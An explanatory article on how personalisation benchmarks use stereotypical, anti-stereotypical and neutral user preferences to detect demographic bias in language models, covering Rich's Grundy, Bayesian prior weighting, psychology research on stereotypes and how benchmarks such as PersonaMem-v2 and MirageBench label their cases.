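# Stereotypical and anti-stereotypical user preferences as tests of demographic bias in personalised language models

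## Personalised assistants, demographic priors and the three kinds of preference

A personalised language model adapts its answers to each user. Two people who ask where to eat on Saturday should get different suggestions, each suited to the person who asked. Tests built on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences examine what such suggestions are based on. Test designers invent users, give them some tastes that fit a common stereotype of their group and others that contradict it, and compare how well a model serves each taste. A model that does well only when the taste fits the stereotype is probably relying on the user's age, sex, nationality or job and making little use of what the user has said.

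Most of the vocabulary comes from two benchmarks (standard sets of test cases for comparing models). In *PersonaMem-v2*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,000 chatbot users and their conversations. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) built the second benchmark, KnowAct, from a sample of those users.

### How an assistant comes to know its user

The simplest source of information about a user is the conversation. A language model works from a context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, so whatever the user typed earlier in a chat can shape the next answer. Commercial assistants add a memory that outlasts the chat. ChatGPT's older "saved memories" relied on explicit requests to remember something. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a memory built on what it calls dreaming, a background process that reviews many past conversations and keeps context that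 came up naturally. McNeal (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* that Anthropic's Claude now adds topics to its memory during a chat. Users can switch sensitive topics on or off.

A model can also infer facts about a user that nobody told it. A first name can suggest the user's sex, a spelling can suggest their country, and a question about pension rules can suggest their age. Sometimes the system supplies such facts directly. In *Know Me, Respond to Me*, the paper on the first PersonaMem benchmark, Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave the models each user's name, age, gender, race and occupation along with the conversation history.

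Users seldom state their preferences plainly in the chat history. Most people use chatbots for tasks such as polishing an email or translating a message, and they mention their likes and needs in passing. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help with an email that mentions a peanut allergy. In a later session, the same user asks for a Thai dish, and the assistant suggests pad thai topped with crushed peanuts. The allergy is an implicit preference, meaning one revealed in a conversation about something else. ("Preference" in this literature covers needs and habits as well as likes.) The evidence is also noisy, because people try out hypothetical requests and paste in messages that someone else wrote, so a remark in the history may not describe the user at all. When the evidence is this thin, an assistant can easily fall back on guesses based on demographics.

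### Persona, preference and prior

A persona is the written profile of a simulated user. It includes age, gender, nationality and occupation, and usually other details such as education, relationships, values and health. A preference is a like, habit or need that the test's designers assign to a persona and that a personalised answer should respect.

*StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) defines a stereotype as an over-generalised belief about a particular group of people. A stereotype need not be an insult; one of the paper's examples is that Asians are good at maths. A demographic prior is an expectation about one user that a model draws from group membership before it weighs any evidence about that individual. Some priors are accurate for a group on average. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) notes that older people are more likely to have trouble hearing, but that this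 does not justify assuming that a particular old person in a story is the one who cannot hear.

A persona's preferences can be stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral, depending on how they relate to the persona's group. KnowAct gives an example of each. One persona enjoys kaiseki, a Japanese meal of many small seasonal courses, which is a stereotypical preference because people commonly associate it with that persona's group. Another likes virtual-reality games, which is an anti-stereotypical preference because it goes against the common association for that persona's group. A third values quiet mornings with a cup of tea, a neutral preference with no strong link to the persona's group.

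These are three different people, and the labels would change if they swapped preferences, because each label depends on both the preference and the persona. Virtual-reality gaming, for example, would be a stereotypical preference for most twenty-year-old computer science students. In the full data, each persona has preferences of all three kinds, so a benchmark can compare the three kinds across the same set of users.

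### The basic logic of the test

Two hypothetical users are both retired women aged 76. While asking the assistant for help with a letter, the first mentioned that she spends her evenings knitting. The second mentioned, also in passing, that she spends hers playing virtual-reality rhythm games. Each now asks the assistant for something new to do on a free afternoon.

Suppose the assistant suggests a knitting circle to the first woman. The suggestion is right, but it is weak evidence that the model used her letter, because a model that ignored the letter and went by her age might have suggested the same thing. If the assistant suggests a new headset game to the second woman, it almost certainly used what she wrote, since nothing about being 76 would lead it to that suggestion. If it suggests the knitting circle to her as well, it probably based both suggestions on age.

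A little arithmetic makes the point more exact. Say a model picks up the preference from the conversation in a share *r* of cases and otherwise guesses, and that its guesses are right with probability *g*. Then

accuracy = *r* + (1 − *r*) × *g*

If, for illustration, *r* is 0.3 and a guess from demographics is right 60% of the time for stereotypical preferences and 10% of the time for anti-stereotypical ones, accuracy is 72% and 37% respectively. The 72% looks respectable even though the model took in the user's words less than a third of the time. Neutral preferences serve as a baseline. With four answer options and no useful prior, *g* is 25% and accuracy is about 48%.

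The accuracy gap is accuracy on stereotypical preferences minus accuracy on anti-stereotypical ones, and it is 35 points here. In general it equals (1 − *r*) times the difference between the two guessing rates, so it shrinks as the model gets better at inferring preferences from the conversation, even if its stereotypes don't change. At *r* = 0.9, the same stereotypes would leave a gap of only 5 points. A large gap is therefore good evidence that a model is guessing from demographics, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it has no stereotypes.

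The premise that nobody can guess an anti-stereotypical preference has some support from a test in which Feng and colleagues put their 1,000 recall questions to four models with no conversation history. Every model scored below 3%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 1.2% on anti-stereotypical preferences, its lowest score for any kind of preference. These results rule out blind luck, but they are weaker evidence about guessing from demographics, because the models saw no persona and so had no group to guess from. The definition provides stronger support, since a preference counts as anti-stereotypical only if the user's group points to a different one. The premise therefore depends on the preferences being labelled correctly.

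### Stereotypes as defaults: Rich's Grundy

Modelling users by their group is much older than language models and began as a deliberate design. In *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, Rich (1979) wanted programs to treat users as individuals without first giving them a long questionnaire, which people answer unreliably. Her solution copied a human shortcut. When people hear that someone is a judge, they assume that person is over forty, well educated and fairly affluent "until shown otherwise".

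Her program, Grundy, recommended novels, as a librarian might. Each stereotype was a list of traits, each with a value and a confidence rating between 0 and 1,000. The ANY-PERSON stereotype supplied middling values with very low confidence ratings, so almost any specific information displaced them. Certain events triggered further stereotypes. For example, the first name John was enough to activate MAN, which predicted a liking for suspense and fast plots, a tolerance of violence and a dislike of romance.

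In Rich's sample dialogue, John describes himself as Jewish, among other things. Grundy infers an interest in religious questions and recommends a novel about a Catholic schoolgirl who nearly becomes a nun. When John turns it down, the program goes through its reasons for the choice, least certain first, until he confirms that the relationship of man to God does not interest him. It then corrects its model of him. Grundy starts with a default based on the group and overrides it with evidence from the individual, which is roughly the behaviour that today's tests are designed to detect.

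The defaults helped. Twenty-three people tried Grundy, and they liked the look of 102 of its 141 recommendations (72%), against 54 of 114 (47%) when the program picked books at random. But Rich reported problems too. For ten users, one or more stereotypes predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science, and nine of the ten had it. The tenth was in effect an anti-stereotypical user. He fitted three of the relevant stereotypes but said he was definitely not interested. Rich also noticed that early inferences counted for more than later ones because they affected which questions and books came next, even though no rule in the program favoured them.

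Grundy stored its stereotypes in a table, where a programmer could read them and lower a rating. A language model learns its associations from training text and doesn't store them in such a table, so researchers have to infer them from its behaviour.

### Stereotype against anti-stereotype in bias tests

The method for doing that came from research on social bias, where paired examples had become standard. In *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences for testing coreference systems, which are programs that work out whom a pronoun refers to. One such sentence might be: "The lawyer thanked the receptionist because she had found the file." The pronoun refers to the receptionist whether it is "she" or "he", but because 90% of American receptionists are women, "she" fits the stereotype and "he" defies it. A system passes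 only if it is equally accurate on both versions. The three systems they tested scored on average 21.1 points higher on the stereotypical versions in F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100.

The size of the gap depended on what other cues the sentence gave. The neural system's gap was 27.2 points on sentences that require knowledge of the world and 11.3 points on sentences where grammar determines the answer. The rule-based system's gap also narrowed on the second kind of sentence, but the third system's widened. Zhao and colleagues warn that a system can pass WinoBias and still be biased.

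StereoSet applied the contrast to language models directly. Each of its 16,995 items offers a stereotypical continuation, an anti-stereotypical one and an unrelated one, for instance that the housekeeper is a Mexican, an American or "a round". The stereotype score is the percentage of items on which the model finds the stereotype more probable than the anti-stereotype, and the ideal is 50, no preference either way. (The unrelated option only checks that the model can tell sense from nonsense. It is not a forerunner of the neutral preference, which is a real taste.)

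BBQ, a set of 58,492 question-answering examples, comes closest to the later tests because it varies how much evidence the text gives. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organise a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. With no further information, the right answer is that we can't tell. A second version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, so the right answer contradicts the stereotype. The models that Parrish and colleagues tested often fell back on stereotypes when the text gave no answer. The effect was much weaker when the text did give the answer, but models were still up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate if that answer fitted the stereotype, and the gap was more than 5 points on gender questions for most models.

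Both sets are still in use. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) treats StereoSet as foundational, and *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) uses BBQ to evaluate its methods for reducing bias.

### From sentences to users

Applying the contrast between stereotype and anti-stereotype to users instead of sentences changes three things. First, a user has an actual preference, so a model can be right or wrong about it. StereoSet has no correct answer and treats an even split between stereotype and anti-stereotype as ideal, but that split is not the goal when predicting a user's preference. Second, the evidence is harder to find. BBQ puts it in the sentence before the question, while in a chat history it may be one aside in an email from weeks earlier, and the model may have inferred the user's group as well. Third, the content is milder, since BBQ uses stereotypes with documented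 harm, while a recommendation for kaiseki is not insulting.

Tests with simulated users are more realistic than the older sets because they resemble the product being studied. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) advises caution in applying WinoBias results to real uses of a model. However, simulated users give the tester less control. WinoBias can swap one pronoun and hold everything else fixed, while a knitter and a gamer differ in more than how stereotypical their hobbies are.

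Part of the harm is that people who are atypical of their group get worse answers than typical members do, and have to correct the assistant or put up with it. Parrish and colleagues would call this stereotype attribution, pinning a group's supposed traits on an individual. They distinguish it from stereotype reinforcement, which here affects typical users too. An assistant that keeps suggesting knitting to older women and video games to young men repeats the stereotype to all of them, including those who like the suggestion. Where a stereotype is true of most of a group, most of its members will be satisfied and have little reason to complain, so the average score can be high even when the rest consistently get poor service.

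## When a model relies too much on a demographic prior

If most 76-year-old women would rather knit than play virtual-reality games, an assistant that knows only a user's age and gender makes the better guess by suggesting a knitting circle, until she says something that suggests otherwise. To judge whether a model relies too much on age, we need a standard for how much it should rely on it. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence.

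### What an ideal reader would answer

With two possible answers, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how many times more probable one answer is than the other before anyone reads the user's messages. The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in those messages by how many times more likely they would be if the first answer were true than if the second were. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are the odds after reading the messages.

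Suppose a user prefers either a knitting circle (option A) or a headset game (option B), and the demographic prior favours A by 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Her messages contain a hint that favours her true preference by 3 to 1. If she prefers A, the odds for A rise to 12 to 1, and an ideal reader, meaning one that follows Bayes' rule exactly, is 92% sure of A. If she prefers B, the odds still favour A by 4 to 3, so the ideal reader gives B only 43% and wrongly answers A. If the hint had favoured B by 10 to 1, the reader would have given B 71% and answered correctly. The reader switches to B once the hint is stronger than 4 to 1, the point at which it exactly cancels the prior.

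Even an ideal reader therefore has an accuracy gap when the evidence is weak. A 3 to 1 hint is right three times in four, but it cannot overturn a 4 to 1 prior in favour of A. The ideal reader therefore answers A every time and scores 100% on stereotypical preferences and 0% on anti-stereotypical ones. A 10 to 1 hint is right ten times in eleven and is strong enough to overturn the prior. The reader follows every such hint and scores 91% on both kinds of preference, so there is no gap. If 30% of a test's items carry the weak hint and the rest carry the strong one, the ideal reader has a gap of 30 points.

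A performance gap between users with stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences is stronger evidence that a model relies too much on demographics if it persists after users have made their preferences clear. A large gap alone doesn't show this, because even an ideal model could have one when it has little evidence of a user's preferences. Its gap should disappear as that evidence becomes decisive.

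### Putting a number on over-reliance

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, which makes room for a weight *w* on the prior:

log posterior odds = *w* × log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

An ideal reader gives the prior a weight of *w* = 1, and one that relies on it too much gives it a weight above 1. Psychologists call the opposite error, a weight below 1, base-rate neglect. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026) defines it this way for judgments of how likely an outcome is given some cue. The table shows how sure three readers would be of option B when B is true and the prior favours A by 4 to 1.

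| Evidence for B | *w* = ½ (neglects the prior) | *w* = 1 (ideal) | *w* = 2 (over-relies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 60% | 43% | 16% |
| 10 to 1 | 83% | 71% | 38% |
| 30 to 1 | 94% | 88% | 65% |

A weight of 2 squares the prior odds, so odds of 4 to 1 for A become 16 to 1. The over-reliant reader therefore still answers A when the evidence favours B by 10 to 1.

Which option a reader picks depends only on the relative weight of the prior and the evidence. In a model the economist David Grether proposed in 1980, each has its own weight, and a reader who halves the weight on the evidence makes the same choices as one who doubles the weight on the prior, though with less confidence. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026), a paper on motivated reasoning, adapts Grether's model and incidentally shows how a weight of 2 on the prior can arise. One of its two parameters multiplies the prior,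 and the other multiplies a posterior that already contains the prior, so setting both to 1 counts the prior twice and the evidence once. An assistant could do something similar if it used the user's age to interpret an ambiguous remark and then counted age again when choosing a suggestion.

Estimating *w* requires hints of different strengths. If a model fails on an anti-stereotypical preference after one faint hint, it may be over-relying on the prior, or it may be doing what an ideal reader would do. A tester can keep the user and the preference fixed and gradually strengthen the hint until the answer flips. If the prior is 4 to 1, *w* is 1 when the answer flips at a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and 2 when it flips at 16 to 1. A single accuracy gap, such as the one from PersonaMem-v2, cannot distinguish over-reliance from ideal reading. KnowAct comes closer because it varies how openly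 users express a preference, but nobody has converted its levels of openness into likelihood ratios.

Testers also need to measure the prior. A reader who gives a weight of 2 to a prior of 4 to 1 makes the same choices as one who gives a weight of 1 to a prior of 16 to 1, but the first relies too much on a reasonable stereotype, while the second correctly weighs an exaggerated one. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) accordingly lists Grether's model and correct updating from a different prior as separate models of human behaviour. To tell them apart in an assistant, a tester could ask for its odds when it has seen only the persona, then check whether its later answers fit those odds.

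*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) makes such an estimate for people, fitting the weights by regression on the logarithms of the probabilities that participants reported. Some participants reported 0 or 1, whose log odds are undefined, so the regression needed a correction for extreme answers. The fit also improved strongly when the model allowed for two types of participant instead of one, which suggests that an average weight can hide differences between participants. Similarly, a language model that relies too much on nationality and neglects age could have an average weight of 1, which would look correct.

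Another problem with chat histories is that no one knows the true likelihood ratio of a remark such as an aside about a headset. In many laboratory studies, the experimenter sets the odds, for instance by drawing balls from cups of known composition. For a chat remark, a tester could estimate the ratio by asking people who don't know the user's group how strongly the remark suggests each preference. The estimate would be rough, probably good enough to reveal a weight of 3 but not one of 1.2.

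### Balanced tests and real populations

Test designers often want equal numbers of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical cases to measure accuracy on both equally well, but this changes the base rates. Suppose 80 of every 100 women in a group prefer A, so a prior of 4 to 1 is accurate, and the hints are right three times in four. A reader who uses the prior always answers A and is right about 80 women. A reader who ignores the prior and follows the hints is right about 75. On a balanced test, where 50 women prefer A and 50 don't, the first reader is right about only 50, while the second is still right about 75.

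The ranking flips even though neither reader has changed. A low overall score on a balanced test is therefore weak evidence that a model would serve a real population badly. A tester who knows the real shares can fix this by weighting the two accuracies by 80% and 20% instead of 50% and 50%. But nobody knows the shares for most of the tastes in these benchmarks, and an invented persona doesn't come from any population that one could survey, so it makes more sense to report the two accuracies separately and treat their average with suspicion.

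Balancing the cases is still worthwhile because the reader who scores best in the population fails all 20 atypical women, and the overall score of 80% does not show this.

### How people weigh the group against the individual

Psychologists have studied the same problem in people. Research on base rates concluded that people give too little weight to what is common in a group, while research on stereotypes concluded that they give it too much. *Base rates, stereotypes, and judgmental accuracy* (1996) explains the contradiction by arguing that beliefs about a group improve judgments when they are true and worsen them when they are false, so researchers have to check whether each belief is true.

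Locksley and colleagues (1980) asked participants how likely a man or a woman was to be assertive. According to Solanki (2024), in *Testing Impression Formation from a Bayesian Perspective*, some participants knew only the person's sex, some also read about uninformative behaviour, and some read about behaviour relevant to assertiveness, such as complaining to a store manager. Participants in the first two groups rated men as more assertive, but reading about a single relevant act removed the difference.

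Rating an assertive man and an assertive woman equally, on their behaviour rather than the stereotype, may be an error under Bayes' rule. If the odds of being assertive are 2 to 1 for men and even for women, an act with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 should raise them to 6 to 1 and 3 to 1. Equal ratings suggest that participants gave the prior no weight. Rasinski and colleagues (1985) objected that this conclusion depends on what the participants themselves believed. They repeated the experiment, got the same ratings, and computed a Bayesian standard from the participants' own estimates. Participants thought that assertive behaviour was stronger evidence of assertiveness in a woman than in a man, so equal ratings did not prove that they had ignored the prior. In the example above, an act with a likelihood ratio of 6 to 1 for a woman and 3 to 1 for a man would bring both to 6 to 1. Measured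 against their own beliefs, participants had revised their stereotype-based judgments too little. The same ratings can thus look like neglect of the stereotype or over-reliance on it, depending on whose priors and likelihood ratios are used. Studies of language models must also choose whose to use.

The broader evidence suggests that facts about a person usually influence judgments more than group membership does. Kunda and Thagard (1996) pooled the experiments then available. According to Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, highly relevant individuating information (facts about the particular person) had an average effect of *r* = .71 on judgments, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Group membership had an average effect of .25 even when participants had no such facts. This difference doesn't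 show that people use the right weights, since the size of each effect depends on how strong the experimenters made the information.

The relevance of the information about a person matters as much as the quantity. Jussim (2006), in *Political Person Perception*, reported experiments in which students guessed the positions of a fictitious senator. When they knew only the senator's party and that the senator supported schools and roads, they guessed that a Democrat was more liberal than a Republican on seven of eight issues, and five of the differences were statistically significant. When they also knew the senator's views on abortion and the Iraq war, party made almost no difference to their guesses on closely related issues. On less related issues, such as welfare, they used both the party and the known views. An ideal reader would do much the same, because a senator's view on abortion is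 stronger evidence of their view on parental notification than of their view on welfare.

Stereotypes do more damage when facts are ambiguous. Kunda and Sherman-Williams (1993), in *Stereotypes and the construal of individuating information*, found that stereotypes affected judgments when the same information was open to several readings, and argued that a stereotype can work by changing what the information seems to mean. A user who writes that she "lost two hours with the headset on" might be listening to audiobooks or playing a game, and her age could affect which reading seems right. Someone who checked only the last step would miss the stereotype, because it had already shaped the evidence. In the formula, the likelihood ratio then depends on the bias under test. This is a strong reason to have the hints rated by judges who don't know the user's group.

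People can also give the right answer while still holding the old association. In *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, Cao and Banaji (2016) introduced participants to Jonathan and Elizabeth, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants who learned that Elizabeth was the doctor said so, but they still linked Jonathan more strongly with "doctor" on the Implicit Association Test, which infers associations from how fast people sort words into categories. This result is not universal, since facts about individuals reversed the implicit stereotype in some of the studies that Rubinstein and Jussim review and only reduced it in others. Preference benchmarks score answers, so they would detect a lingering association only if it changed the assistant's suggestions.

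### The dispute over accurate priors

The discussion so far treats a weight of 1 as correct, but many people would say that an assistant should not guess from sex or race at all, even when the guess is statistically sound. Cao and Banaji call this the fairness principle. If we know only that either Jonathan or Elizabeth is a doctor, we should consider them equally likely to be the doctor. In the formula, this means setting *w* to 0.

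In *Stereotypes and Person Perception*, Jussim argues that an accurate stereotype gives people the best available prediction when they know nothing about an individual. If they have ambiguous information about the person, they should combine it with the stereotype, and if they have clear and relevant information, they should usually ignore the stereotype. He cites a study by Brodt and Ross (1998) that resembles the personalisation problem. Students saw photographs of residents of a "preppie" and a "hippie" dormitory and predicted their preferences, such as whether they would rather eat at a vegetarian restaurant or a hamburger joint. Predictions that fitted the dormitory's reputation were right 66% of the time, and those that went against it were right 43% of the time. The study supports Jussim on average accuracy, but a third of the stereotypical predictions were still wrong. Residents may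 also have picked a dormitory that suited their tastes, which people can't do with a demographic trait such as age.

This defence covers only accurate stereotypes, and Bian and Cimpian doubt that many stereotypes can be called accurate. People agree more readily that Asians are good at maths than that Asians are right-handed, even though they know that right-handedness is far more common. Such beliefs are generic claims about a kind of person and don't track how common a trait is. In *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Jussim replies that a theory about how people form beliefs cannot show that the beliefs are false without comparing them with data. That seems right about people's stereotypes, but much of the text that language models learn from consists of generic claims, so there is little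 reason to assume that a model's prior matches a real percentage until someone has checked.

The moral objection to relying on a demographic prior still applies when the prior is accurate. The philosopher Lawrence Blum holds that social psychology can't settle what is wrong with stereotyping without moral philosophy. *The Specter of Normative Conflict* offers a hard case in which a restaurant guest in a hurry, knowing that 90% of the valets are Black, mistakes a Black guest at the door for a valet. The evidence seemed strong, yet this looks like racial profiling, and unjust social structures helped produce the pattern behind the assumption.

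A defender of accurate priors can answer that the 90% figure doesn't support the guess on its own. If nine valets and thirty guests are Black, only nine of the thirty-nine Black men present are valets, or 23%. Applying Bayes' rule would have prevented this mistake. But this reply fails if the restaurant has only three Black guests, because nine of the twelve Black men are then valets, or 75%. The guess is now probably right, but the three guests still have a complaint, and they have it again at the next restaurant. High average accuracy doesn't help people when the guess is wrong about them each time. Barack Obama has said that every Black professional man of his age has had someone hand him car keys while he waited for his own car.

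The law sometimes accepts that argument. Cao and Banaji note that American courts have rejected the use of base rates to determine guilt and that the European Union has banned insurance premiums based on gender. Defenders of using group information can point out that a wrong restaurant tip does much less harm than a wrongful conviction, and that ignoring group information has drawbacks too. In the example of the 100 women, moving *w* from 1 to 0 lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 75%. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75% for typical users and rises from 0% to 75% for atypical users. Whether the gain for atypical users justifies losing five points of overall accuracy depends on the stakes and on which group is involved, and Bayes' rule doesn't address either.

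Neither side defends a weight above 1. Cao and Banaji hold that once the facts about a person are clear, base rates and fairness are both irrelevant, and Jussim largely agrees. The dispute is about users who have revealed little. An assistant can ask these users what they prefer, which participants in these experiments could not do. Rich built Grundy's stereotypes to spare people a long questionnaire, but an assistant needs only one question to find out whether someone would rather knit or play a game.

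## How stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and neutral cases are written

Designers of personalisation tests usually want their simulated users to be believable, so they tend to make them typical. *PersonaLens* (2025), a benchmark with 1,500 user profiles, specifies that a user's taste in music should align with their age and cultural background. A test for over-reliance also needs preferences that contradict stereotypes, and someone has to decide what the stereotypes are and write those preferences. Researchers have applied the labels "stereotypical", "anti-stereotypical" or "neutral" to a persona's individual preferences, to whole personas, and to foods and hobbies with no persona at all.

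### Preferences written for a persona

Jiang and colleagues built PersonaMem-v2 from PersonaHub, a collection of a billion short descriptions of imaginary people. For each of their 1,000 users, they took a random description and expanded it into a full persona. The attributes vary between personas and include familiarity with technology and conversational style. Jiang and colleagues included mental and physical health because people increasingly use chatbots for personal care, where the stakes are high.

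GPT-5, the OpenAI model that generated and checked all the data, then wrote preferences for each persona. In an invented example, the description might be "a retired bus driver who restores old radios", and the expanded persona a 71-year-old man in Glasgow with two daughters and a heart condition. A stereotypical preference for him could be watching football in the pub, an anti-stereotypical one taking ballet classes, and a neutral one sleeping with the window open. GPT-5 also wrote preferences about health and therapy, such as a need for low-salt recipes.

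Jiang and colleagues then removed repetitions and contradictions. For stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences, they also had GPT-5 guess the persona from the preference alone. They generally kept generating preferences and retained only those that passed every filter. Finally, they turned each finished preference into a conversation of two to six turns.

The health and therapy preferences have no stereotype label, though some could have one. Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who feels out of place when returning to Bhutan after long stays in Europe. A model might well guess this feeling from the user's nationality and travel history.

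It is unclear how many preferences the process produced. Jiang and colleagues report over 20,000 in their text and 26,000 in a comparison with other benchmarks, or 20 to 26 per persona. But Feng and colleagues kept only personas with more than 70 preferences, and the 685 personas that passed this filter and two others would alone have at least 48,635. The two groups probably counted different things. Many preferences come with a later revision or a request to forget them (81.7% of those tested in KnowAct do), and counting these entries separately could explain much of the difference.

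The PersonaMem-v2 paper doesn't break the total down by kind. It also doesn't print the prompts, so readers can't tell what definition of a stereotype GPT-5 used. KnowAct's sample has 229 stereotypical, 252 anti-stereotypical and 257 neutral preferences, but these numbers come from quotas and can't be used to estimate the proportions in the full data.

### Labels for whole people

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) labels whole personas as stereotypical, anti-stereotypical ("counter-stereotypical" in the paper) or neutral. Its benchmark, MirageBench, measures how often models make claims about a user that go beyond what the user has revealed. It has 150 personas, 50 of each type. Each persona has a profile of 15 attributes, such as age, job, diet, pet and one quirk, and three facts that the user has mentioned to the assistant. These facts usually reveal the job and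 a hobby or two. The model receives no information about the other 12 or so attributes.

Sun and colleagues wrote eight of the personas by hand, took 70 from PersonaMem-v2 and had a language model generate the other 72. The generation prompt names a category and an occupation. For anti-stereotypical personas, it adds the instruction to "deliberately give attributes that defy the common expectations" for the occupation. It has no such instruction for the other two categories, so the model had to infer what a stereotypical or neutral person would be like. Each persona from PersonaMem-v2 came with preferences of all three kinds, so assigning one to a single category requires a judgment about the person as a whole.

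Two of the hand-written personas illustrate the labels. Alex Chen, a stereotypical persona, is a 28-year-old software engineer who is introverted but friendly and enjoys rock climbing, reading science fiction and cooking Italian food. The assistant learns that Alex works at a startup in Seattle and went climbing last weekend, and that a cat named Pixel ruined Alex's coffee this morning. Derek Park, an anti-stereotypical persona, is a 30-year-old kindergarten teacher who knits, bakes sourdough, lifts weights competitively and listens to death metal and classical piano. He tells the assistant that one of his students finally learned to tie their shoes, that he spent three weeks knitting a scarf for his girlfriend, and that he has just deadlifted 500 pounds.

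Derek's three facts show that he is unusual, which gives a model some reason to expect that stereotypes may not fit him. An anti-stereotypical user who had mentioned only ordinary things would probably be a harder test. Another limitation is that the three groups contain different people with different jobs. PersonaMem-v2 avoids some of that variation by giving each person preferences of all three kinds.

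### Labels for single items

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, did not use detailed personas because they were studying the reverse inference, from a user's interests to the user's group. They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits, about 33 for each of 12 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status. Miso soup is on the list for Asian users, beer for men, going to the mall for adolescents and laziness for people of low socio-economic status. A template turns each item into a message from a simulated user, who might say that miso soup is their favourite food and ask what else to try.

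The foods, drinks and hobbies come from 141 social science articles in fields such as nutrition, consumer research and child development. The traits come from BBQ, which Parrish and colleagues wrote by hand. More than half of the items are hobbies (214), followed by foods (133), traits (40) and drinks (23). This total of 410 probably includes the six neutral items, among them bread, water and watching films. Neplenbroek and colleagues found no stereotypical items for non-binary people and no character trait free of stereotypes.

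These items are anti-stereotypical only in relation to a particular group. In some conversations, the user states their group and then brings up items from another group's list, such as a man asking about clothing design. This makes it clear which group's stereotype the item contradicts. The contrast can be weak, though, because an item that people associate with one group may be ordinary in another, as going to the mall is for adults.

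### Which group does the preference go against?

When a persona has many attributes, it is often unclear whether a case is stereotypical or anti-stereotypical. Derek Park is a man and a kindergarten teacher, and the traits that make him unusual for one of these groups are often typical of the other.

| Derek's trait | Stereotype of kindergarten teachers | Stereotype of men |
|---|---|---|
| Knitting | Fits | Defies |
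| Competitive weightlifting | Defies | Fits |
| Death metal | Defies | Fits |
| Teaching kindergarten | – | Defies |

Calling Derek anti-stereotypical is reasonable because of his mix of traits. But a model could correctly assume that he loves arts and crafts from a stereotype about his job, or that he loves the gym from a stereotype about his sex.

The same problem can distort the scores on individual preferences. Suppose a 76-year-old woman who plays virtual-reality games used to design video games. Her preference goes against stereotypes about her age and sex but fits those about her former profession. If it is labelled simply "anti-stereotypical", a model that suggests a headset game because of her old job is scored as if it had used what she said. The accuracy gap then understates how much the model relies on stereotypes. Labels that included the attribute as well as the direction, such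 as "defies age, fits occupation", would reveal such cases. Neplenbroek and colleagues' items already include the attribute.

Occupation needs particular care because most people choose their jobs partly according to their interests, which they can't do with age. A guess that a software engineer reads science fiction is more likely to be right than a guess about hobbies from race, and fewer people would object to it. MirageBench relies heavily on occupation, at least in the 72 generated personas. Sun and colleagues illustrate their groups with a female nurse who enjoys yoga and a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and in both cases the stereotype depends on gender as well as the job. We can therefore learn something from MirageBench about stereotyping by occupation, partly combined with gender, but much less about stereotyping by race or age.

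### Are the neutral cases neutral?

Neutral preferences are useful as a baseline only if knowing the user's group doesn't help predict them. Yet they get less scrutiny than stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences. The persona inference check in PersonaMem-v2 covers only those two kinds, and the MirageBench prompt doesn't define "neutral".

Some preferences have no link to a group but are so common that a model can guess them anyway. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives the example of disliking fast food, which a model might get right by common sense without using any information about the user. In the earlier arithmetic, if neutral preferences were common enough that half of the model's guesses were right, its score on them would rise from 48% to 65%, not far below its 72% on stereotypical ones. Comparing the stereotypical score with that higher baseline would make the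 model's stereotypes look less helpful than they were.

Other tastes are neutral for some personas and stereotypical for others. Many people would call KnowAct's neutral example, quiet mornings with tea, a stereotype if the persona were British. Bread is an unremarkable food in Amsterdam, where Neplenbroek and colleagues work, but less so where rice is the staple. They couldn't find a single neutral trait, so neutrality is probably a matter of degree. The MirageBench results also hint at this, since the models over-inferred about neutral personas almost as often as about stereotypical ones.

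### Who decides what is a stereotype?

Whether a preference is stereotypical depends on what people think, but benchmark designers seldom ask them. Some designers avoid deciding what is stereotypical where they can. For example, *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a test of models that respond to speech, has no separate category for personalising answers to elderly speakers, because defining one would require assumptions about their abilities or needs that could also be stereotypes.

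In PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5 decides which preferences are stereotypical, anti-stereotypical or neutral. The main advantage is coverage, since published lists don't include personas as specific as a retired Glaswegian bus driver who restores radios. GPT-5 may also share the associations that the test is trying to detect in the models under test. But this can bias comparisons if its associations are closer to some models' than to others'. In their comparison of leading systems, Jiang and colleagues tested only OpenAI models, including several versions of GPT-5, and the labels probably match those models' associations better than they would match another company's. A model with different stereotypes could have a smaller accuracy gap even if it relied on its stereotypes just as much.

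Models also produce associations that aren't stereotypes. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) notes that text data may associate women with both breast cancer and nursing, but only nursing is a common stereotype. Neplenbroek and colleagues raise a related objection to an earlier study in which a language model wrote conversations to suit a user's demographics. That model conveyed the user's group mostly through its own stereotypes, so nobody could isolate the effect of those stereotypes on the model that read the conversations.

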